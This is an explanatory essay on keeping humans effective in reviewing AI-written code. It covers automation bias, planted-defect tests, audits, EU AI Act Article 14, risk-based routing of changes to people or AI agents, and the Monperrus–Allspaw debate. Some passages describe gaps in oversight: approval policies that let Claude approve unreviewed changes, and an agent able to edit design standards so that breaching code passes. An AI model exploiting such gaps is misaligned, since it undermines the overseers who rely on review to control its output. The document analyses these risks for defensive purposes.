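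A tool can offer a staged review or enforce it. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026), a design study of how people review multi-file changes written by language models, proposes a review in three levels. Five respondents to its follow-up survey wanted to skip the levels and move freely between the views. Allowing this seems sensible until there is evidence that a fixed order helps reviewers find more problems.

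### Overrides that require a reason

When the shop's AI reviewer blocks the monthly report on 200,000 orders, the developer may be right that the rule doesn't fit. If the developer has to give a reason for disagreeing, the rule's owner can use it to add an exception, so that the AI reviewer stops raising that false alarm. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* proposes a similar loop, in which a retrospective stage at the end of the process allows evidence from past reviews to inform later ones.

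Some developers already do this informally. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 25% said they or their colleagues add people's review feedback to the AI's instructions or context. One interviewee said that the AI's reviews were getting better because people kept adjusting its instructions. Neither the survey result nor the interview shows that writing a reason makes a reviewer think harder.

Requiring reviewers to explain why they disagree with the AI could make them defer to it more. If disagreeing means writing a paragraph and agreeing takes one click, people in a hurry will agree more often, which increases commission errors. A team can reduce this imbalance by offering a short list of reasons and an optional comment. It can also sometimes ask people who accept a blocking finding to point to the line that breaks the rule.

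Code authors have an interest in merging their own changes, so someone else may need to check their reasons for rejecting a suggestion. Mitchell and colleagues recommend *role separation*, where the person overseeing an AI doesn't benefit from the outcome. If Cloudflare adopted this, a colleague would have to confirm an author's "won't fix" reply, at least when the rule is enforced. This would add a delay and might annoy people whose reasons are good, so it suits a few important rules better than every suggestion.

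### Rotating reviewers

Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers so that no one handles too large a share of the AI-written code. Mitchell and colleagues propose rotating people between tasks, or between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. Both proposals aim to prevent habituation, which could lead to errors of omission and commission. Neither group tested rotation.

In the study by Yu and colleagues, half of the 400 reviewers had submitted 17 reviews or fewer, yet approvals still rose from the earlier half of each person's reviews to the later half. If habituation caused the rise, it may set in quickly, and rotating reviewers once a year would do little to prevent it.

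Rotation also has a serious drawback for architecture, because a reviewer needs to know the code. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 30% of developers had narrowed the part of the codebase they review. They ranked this near the top of their strategies for managing attention, almost level with setting aside more time. A reviewer who moves to the payments team every few weeks may bring a fresh perspective, but won't know that the team plans to retire a service.

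Mitchell and colleagues' second option avoids much of this problem. The same people could keep reviewing the code they know, but work without the AI's comments one week in five. They would practise finding breaches themselves, and the shop could compare what they report with and without the AI. Changes reviewed in the unassisted weeks would not benefit from the AI's findings unless someone compared them with the reviewer's before the merge.

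### Audits, dashboards and second reviews

Yu and colleagues also suggest flagging long runs of approvals by one reviewer for a second look. This is easy to automate, but a long run is weak evidence of inattention. If 2% of changes break a rule, there is a 36% chance that none of 50 consecutive changes does, and a careful reviewer might rightly approve them all. In the researchers' data, only five of the 400 reviewers approved everything they saw, while 52 approved nothing. The check would have flagged few of those reviewers, but it might flag nearly everybody at a company where most changes are approved.

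Their third proposal is a dashboard that shows reviewers how their own approval rate has changed, along with data on defects found later. The defect data is essential because a rising approval rate may just mean that the code is improving. For architectural rules, though, this data would be of little use for months or years. Mitchell and colleagues suggest other signals, such as review times that don't increase as changes become more complex, or a reviewer who stops asking for more information when the stakes rise.

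Reviewers who know that a dashboard counts approvals can improve their figures by occasionally requesting a trivial change. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that people may game such measures. They also point out that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the data to evaluate performance. Showing each reviewer's trend only to that reviewer would reduce both risks, and the team could still look at combined figures.

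To test approval decisions directly, the team could pick approved changes at random and have another engineer review them without seeing the AI's comments or the first reviewer's. But missed breaches are rare. Suppose 1,000 approved changes include eight with a breach that both the AI and the first reviewer missed. A random sample of 50 would contain none of the eight about two times in three. At 20 minutes per review, the team would usually spend nearly 17 hours without finding a missed breach.

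The sample can still reveal other problems, such as reviewers approving code they didn't understand. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* argues that organisations need to keep understanding AI-written work and stay accountable for it. At the shop, an auditor could ask a reviewer why the change she approved gets its data from one service and not another. Five minutes of questions might show more about how carefully she read the change than another person's full review would. The auditor has to ask soon after the approval, though, or the questions will mostly test her memory.

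### Planted defects

The most direct way to check whether reviewers are paying attention is to plant a defect and see whether they catch it. Mitchell and colleagues call these planted errors canaries and suggest that missing one could prompt a break, a change of task or retraining, though that seems premature after a single miss.

To test for omission errors, a team could add a query that the standards forbid to a realistic change and have the AI reviewer post an ordinary approval. To test for commission errors, it could attach a false finding to correct code. The test also needs some correct changes with no false finding, because a reviewer who always disagrees with the AI would otherwise get a perfect score.

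A planted architectural defect is harder to build than a typo because it has to look like a plausible shortcut. Wynter used planted defects to test AI agents, and parts of the method would also work for people. Each pull request added a small, believable feature in the project's own style. One kind of defect was a new command without the test that the project's rules required. Before opening a pull request, Wynter wrote down how to detect its defect automatically, then confirmed that the check found it in the changed code but not in the original. The shop could use a check like this to block the merge if a reviewer approves a planted defect.

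Developers may object that planted defects waste their time, and each one does use up a real review. If each member of a ten-person team gets two a month and spends 15 minutes on each, the team spends five hours a month on them, plus the time needed to write them. Those 20 reviews would give only a rough estimate of the team's catch rate. If the team caught 12 of the defects, its true rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%. Two tests are far too few to assess one person, so the shop shouldn't use them to rank people. It could combine the results over several months to see whether the team's catch rate is falling.

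Planted defects take time, but they have an advantage over random second reviews because every test has a known answer. The five hours would produce 20 measurements, while the 17 hours of second reviews in the earlier example would usually find no missed breach. Planted defects might also keep reviewers alert by making breaches less rare, although the tests could then overstate how attentive reviewers were before. The team should know that the programme exists and learn the result of each test afterwards. Otherwise, reviewers may reasonably feel that their employer is trying to trick them.

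### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act explicitly names automation bias. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on their output. Mitchell and colleagues note that overseers must also be able to interpret, disregard and override that output. These duties were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2, 2027 at the latest for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, so companies should check which date is now in force. An ordinary AI code reviewer probably falls outside Article 14, because the list does not include code review. It does include AI systems that employers use to monitor and evaluate workers' performance. A company that had an AI score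 its reviewers' vigilance and used the scores in appraisals could therefore come under the Act, even if its code reviewer did not.

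## Which changes a person should still judge

A team with a long queue of pull requests doesn't have time to use pre-commitment, planted defects and second reviews on every change. It could let automated checks and an AI reviewer handle most changes, and reserve people for those where their judgement adds most. These aren't always the riskiest changes, because the value of a human review depends on how likely the automated checks are to have missed a problem, how likely the person is to find it, and how much harm it would do.

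Suppose the online shop has two pull requests waiting, with invented numbers for each. One changes how the shop calculates bills. A mistake would cause 400 hours of work, but after thorough tests and an AI review there is only a 0.5% chance that one remains. A human reviewer would find it 40% of the time, so her review saves 0.8 hours on average. The other pull request adds a small feature that has a 10% chance of relying on a service the team plans to retire. Undoing that would take only 40 hours, but a reviewer who knows the plan would spot the problem 60% of the time, so her review saves 2.4 hours on average. Most routing rules would still send her the billing change first.

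### Criteria for routing changes

Anthropic's *Claude Approvals*, the documentation for a tool released in 2026, describes a routing policy in which a team writes rules for how many people must approve a change to particular files. A rule can also depend on facts such as the number of changed lines or who opened the pull request, or on a language model's judgement of the change's risk. If several rules match a change, the strictest applies.

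Four criteria come up often, and each can let the wrong change through.

| Criterion | A change it sends to a person | A change it wrongly lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of failure | An edit to payment code | Three lines in the order page that query the database directly |
| Reversibility | A script that deletes a database column | A shortcut that is easy to undo today but that other pages will copy |
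| Novelty | The first use of a new library | The fortieth forbidden query, which looks like the other 39 |
| Effect on the design | A new dependency between two modules | A feature that relies on a service due for retirement, which the module already uses |

The first three would miss the shop's three-line edit, because it is short, sits in a folder of page code, passes every test and takes a minute to undo. If other pages already contain such queries, it isn't new either. It would probably count as trivial under Cloudflare's risk tiers. A program that compares the dependencies before and after the change would detect it, but would miss the feature that relies on the service due to be retired, because that dependency already exists.

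Reviewers have traditionally also considered who wrote the code, but this has become less useful because they often can't tell how much of a change its author examined. One interviewee told Newman and colleagues that every pull request now needs "the exact same scrutiny as if an intern has written the code".

Refactors can look safer to approve than they are, because they reorganise code without changing what it does. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* asked reviewers how willing they were to accept changes without asking for more explanation once the automated tests had passed. They were less willing when an AI had written the change, and the gap was largest for refactors meant to preserve behaviour. Their caution seems reasonable, because tests of behaviour reveal little about whether the new structure fits the design.

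The size of a change helps indicate where AI reviewers will miss bugs. Yang and colleagues found that AI reviewers do worse on larger and more varied pull requests, and recommend scaling both automated and human effort to a change's complexity. A team that followed this advice would still need another way to catch problems in small changes, such as a three-line edit.

Having a language model judge the risk avoids some of these crude rules, but creates a new problem if the same model also reviews the code. A model that doesn't know about the planned retirement could rate the change as low-risk and then find nothing wrong with it. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* warns that a misclassified change could bypass rigorous review, and suggests an extra stage to check routing decisions. Claude Approvals has an "observe mode", which reports what a policy would decide without enforcing it.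 The shop could use this mode for a month while people still reviewed everything, then count the design problems they found in changes the policy would have let through.

A policy can also require less than it seems. In Claude Approvals, the author can count as the one person a rule requires, so nobody else has to look at the change. A rule that lets Claude approve doesn't start a review by itself, so Claude can approve a change that hasn't been reviewed.

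The largest published trial of routing is at Meta, where Adams and colleagues describe RADAR, a system that reviews and merges low-risk changes automatically and sends riskier ones to people. RADAR has merged hundreds of thousands of changes. These were reverted at a third of the rate of other changes and caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. Since RADAR selects low-risk changes, they should have done better than the rest even if its review added nothing. It is more informative that Meta saw no loss of safety when it loosened the risk threshold from the 25th to the 50th percentile. Adams and colleagues leave longer-term effects to future work.

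### How the Claude Code team reviews changes

Claude writes about 90% of the code for Anthropic's Claude Code. According to Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, the team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author, and with no increase in reverts or incidents. It tracks how many people approve each change, how much they comment and how long changes wait for them. If reverts or incidents rose, the team would conclude that it had only moved the work from review to repair.

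A change passes through these layers:

| Layer | What happens |
|---|---|
| Before the pull request | Claude runs the tests, build and linter, and a second agent reviews the diff in a fresh session |
| Required checks | Programs check the code and run tests on several platforms, and any failure blocks the merge |
| AI code review | Several agents look for bugs, and others vote on each finding before the system ranks those that survive |
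| Security review | A separate AI review looks for security problems; an open finding from either review blocks the merge |
| Human approval | A classifier decides whether the change needs no person, one or two |
| Merge queue | The checks run again on the latest shared code with the change applied |
| Release | Anthropic employees use the change first, then it reaches customers gradually |

After the release, the author and the engineer on call watch for problems, and can quickly switch off a feature or undo a change. The team's rule is "You land it, you own it", which makes whoever merges a change responsible for it. The rule matters most where the classifier asks for no reviewer, because nobody else can be held responsible. It works less well if the owner doesn't understand the code. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 49% of developers said authors were more often unable to explain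 or justify a change than before AI-assisted coding, and 26% said less often.

Changes to some files always need a person's approval. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), a practitioner's response to the team's account, lists billing, the program that updates Claude Code on users' machines, and the files that control the automated checks. An agent's approval never counts as a person's. In *Running an AI-native engineering org*, Anthropic adds legal questions, security-sensitive code and judgements about what makes a good product, and expects the list to change as models improve. *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) describes a command that opens and looks after pull requests but will not commit changes to the files that set rules for the AI, so the developer has to do that herself. Design standards should have the same protection, because an agent that can edit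 a standard can change it to allow code that would otherwise breach it.

In most of these areas, a mistake could do sudden, visible harm. Simon Willison, who interviewed the team, reports that people still review critical changes but that the team increasingly relies on AI for the product's "outer layers". This division makes sense for bugs, because a fault in a menu does less damage than one in the core. It is riskier for architectural rules, many of which limit what the outer layers may do. For example, the developer put the forbidden query in the shop's order page, which is in the outermost layer.

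From June to September 2026, merged pull requests more than doubled and the share the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. This is good evidence that the process didn't cause a surge of obvious failures, but the number of reverts may still have risen. For example, if the team had reverted 50 of 1,000 changes in June, doubling the changes and cutting the share by 40% would give 60 reverts among 2,000. Better models and smaller changes could also have lowered the share, whatever the reviewers did.

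Anthropic sells tools for working this way. In November it launched Claude Ship, which combines an AI reviewer, an agent that handles comments and failed checks, and Claude Approvals. When Anthropic released the AI reviewer, its *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* said the tool would not approve pull requests because "that's still a human call". But Claude can now post an approving review where a customer's policy allows it.

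paddo's main objection is that Claude does all the AI reviewing, so the voting agents may share the same blind spots. paddo's own logs contain 51 reviews in which another company's model looked at a change that Claude had already reviewed, and 29 of these reviews found at least one serious bug. Many of them covered the same changes, however. One large pull request accounts for 12 of the 29, and the serious bugs came from only about ten changes. Claude itself judged which of the bugs were real, and some of the code had changed between reviews. paddo gives no comparable figure for a second review by Claude, which might have found some of the same bugs.

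### Would reverts and incidents reveal damage to the design?

Developers probably won't revert the shop's forbidden queries for a long time, because the queries work and the extra days they add to a later database change look like ordinary work. By then other code may also depend on the queries, so developers will work around them rather than break that code. The worst design damage may therefore be the least likely to show up as a revert.

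Eventually one page's copy of the permission check will be wrong and a customer will see someone else's orders. The team may draw too narrow a lesson from that incident. paddo reports that the Claude Code team turns every past incident into a test for its AI reviewer, and drops any change to the reviewer that doesn't raise its score. This is a good way to stop bugs from recurring, but a test based on the shop's incident would reward the AI for noticing a faulty permission check. The AI could pass without objecting to the query that made the extra check necessary. Design damage that causes no incident would never become a test.

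Agents can spread poor design through a codebase. An interviewee told Newman and colleagues that language models repeat the patterns they find in poor code. It is still reasonable to argue that untidy designs matter less if an agent can correct forty files in ten minutes, and that repairing them later may take less work than having people guard against them now. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the team's claim that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase. That is true of most large programs, but if people also stop reading changes to the parts they do know, fewer of them will notice a poor pattern spreading.

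There is also no clear evidence that designs are getting worse. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, a third of developers said that code broke architectural or stylistic conventions at least half the time, but about as many thought this had become less common since AI-assisted coding began as thought it had become more common. A team could check its own code by counting forbidden dependencies each month with its existing dependency tests and tracking how many files developers have to change to add a typical feature.

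### The argument for ending mandatory human review

*The End of Code Review*, a June 2026 paper by Martin Monperrus of KTH, a Swedish university, makes the most explicit case that most changes need no human reviewer. Its argument has four main steps.

1. Code review has four goals: finding defects, enforcing standards, passing on knowledge and keeping the team aware of how the code is changing.
2. AI agents can serve each goal at lower cost. They check every change without tiring, and can write explanations and summaries whenever someone needs them.
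3. Having people review AI-written code is a dead end. Its mistakes look plausible, so reviewers approve it as a formality, and the queue grows with every gain in coding speed.
4. Review takes 10% to 15% of developers' working hours at large organisations. As agents catch more, a human review adds less but costs the same, and for routine changes it is no longer worth the cost.

Monperrus concludes that an agent's approval is enough for most features, bug fixes, dependency updates and refactors. People would still approve high-risk changes, new architectural choices and regulated code for which a named person must answer. Despite its title, the paper proposes a policy for routing changes to agents or people, and, as with the others, it is difficult to recognise which changes need a person's approval.

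The third step is the strongest because studies of real projects show that people review more lightly as volumes rise, although overload may explain this better than misplaced trust. The second step is weaker. The paper gives no separate argument that agents can maintain team awareness, and their summaries only inform people who read them. On defects, the best AI reviewer that Yang and colleagues tested still missed a fifth of the bugs that human reviewers had caught. The fourth step depends on how much people still add, and the paper offers no new measurements. It also calls agents' reviews deterministic, but reviews by language models generally aren't.

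In reply to the objection that judging whether a change fits the long-term design takes a human, Monperrus argues that pull request review rarely does this anyway, and that design documents, ADRs and separate architecture reviews are better places for it. Li and colleagues' study of open-source projects supports the first claim, since it found few review comments about architecture. But an ADR only states a decision, and something still has to check that the code follows it. The survey by Newman and colleagues also suggests that authors now discuss designs less before submitting code. If a reviewer first sees the design in the pull request, removing her from that review also removes the architecture review.

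### Allspaw's reply, and a test on architectural rules

Allspaw (2026), writing for the consultancy Adaptive Capacity Labs, disputes the first two steps in *There is more to code review than (automatable) detection*. Allspaw calls the reasoning a "substitution myth", in which people divide a job into separate functions, show that a machine can perform each one, and conclude that the person doing the job is redundant. This overlooks how people combine those functions and adapt to circumstances that nobody listed.

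Allspaw's best example is confusion. When an experienced engineer doesn't understand a diff, her confusion suggests that the code is too complex, the abstraction is wrong or the intent is unclear. A language model can always process the code, so it doesn't give this signal. Human reviewers also ask whether a change should exist at all, notice what is missing, and know things that the repository doesn't contain, such as last week's incident or another team's plan to withdraw an interface. They look harder because they will be responsible for the approval, and when they discuss the code with its author, both come to understand it differently.

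The two positions fare differently on different architectural problems.

| Problem | What it takes to notice it | Whose argument fits better |
|---|---|---|
| A page imports the database library | A dependency test | Monperrus |
| An API change has no matching OpenAPI entry | The rule, and a search of the repository | Monperrus, if the AI has both |
| A feature relies on a service due for retirement | Knowledge of the team's plans | Allspaw, until someone writes the plan down |
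| Payments code now needs order history, and no rule forbids it | Someone who finds this odd and asks why | Allspaw |

An AI can report that something is missing if a written rule says it should exist. The OpenAPI case shows this, so Allspaw goes too far in saying that agents review only what is there. The claim is more convincing when no rule exists. In the payments case, a human reviewer who can't say what is wrong may still ask why the two modules need each other, while an AI would more likely explain what the dependency does. The answer to the reviewer's question may lead the team to move the code or write a new standard.

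Confusion is an unreliable signal, however. A good design may confuse a new employee, and a tired reviewer may approve code she doesn't understand rather than admit she is confused. Using AI can also suppress the signal. Of the developers who told Newman and colleagues how they use AI for review, 79% said they use it to understand pull requests or guide their review. If the AI clearly explains a muddled design before the reviewer has tried to follow it, she may never find out that it was muddled. Allspaw describes what an expert can contribute with time and attention, but does not measure how often reviewers do so in practice.

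Writing down what reviewers know would let AI reviewers catch some problems that people now have to catch. Developers in the survey ranked documenting implicit knowledge among the most helpful strategies. If the shop recorded the planned retirement next to the service's code, an AI reviewer could flag new uses of the service. One interviewee warned that agents sometimes enforce recorded decisions more strictly than anyone intended, so the shop would also have to record how firm the plan is.

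### What reviewers are doing already

Newman and colleagues offer the best evidence on how this division of work is developing, from 24 interviews and 2,590 survey responses at one large company. They chose most interviewees for their heavy review loads and sent the survey to a random sample of developers who had recently commented on code. Only 9% of those invited to take the survey gave usable answers, so people with strong views about review may be overrepresented.

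The shift towards design and intent, which 71% of developers reported, has two causes that are hard to separate. Some interviewees trusted AI to clear up small errors, which left them free to consider the design. Others focused on the design because they had no time to read the details. The same survey answer could therefore reflect a better review or a less thorough one. More than half also said they spend more effort checking that a change addresses the right problem. This may be the kind of judgement Allspaw wants to preserve, or extra work caused by authors who don't explain their changes.

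AI review has not visibly relieved the pressure on reviewers. The researchers compared four measures of how much developers used or encountered AI review with how hard they found it to keep up with pull requests, and none was associated with less difficulty. Developers who had used AI for review themselves reported slightly more difficulty, most likely because overloaded reviewers turn to AI, as several interviewees described doing. Most developers said that AI made their reviews faster, so it may speed up each review while the number of reviews grows.

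Many reviewers already prioritize what they review. When asked what they now do more than they used to, 57% said they choose what to focus on within a pull request, 40% said they sort their queue by importance or by where they can add most, and 36% said they judge a change's risk before deciding how closely to read it. Reviewers did not rate any of these strategies as clearly more helpful than the others or than setting aside more time, and the researchers did not measure the strategies' actual effects.

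A person can also judge the design without reading all the code. Developers ranked giving reviewers more context about the author's intent as one of the two most helpful strategies that didn't involve AI review. One engineering manager asks authors to submit a short plan with each change, describing the design, the reasons for it and the pattern they followed. A reviewer could read the plan in minutes and ask why a new feature needs a service the team is about to retire. The plan wouldn't reveal the order page's query if the developer added it as a shortcut and didn't mention it, so the shop would still need its dependency test.
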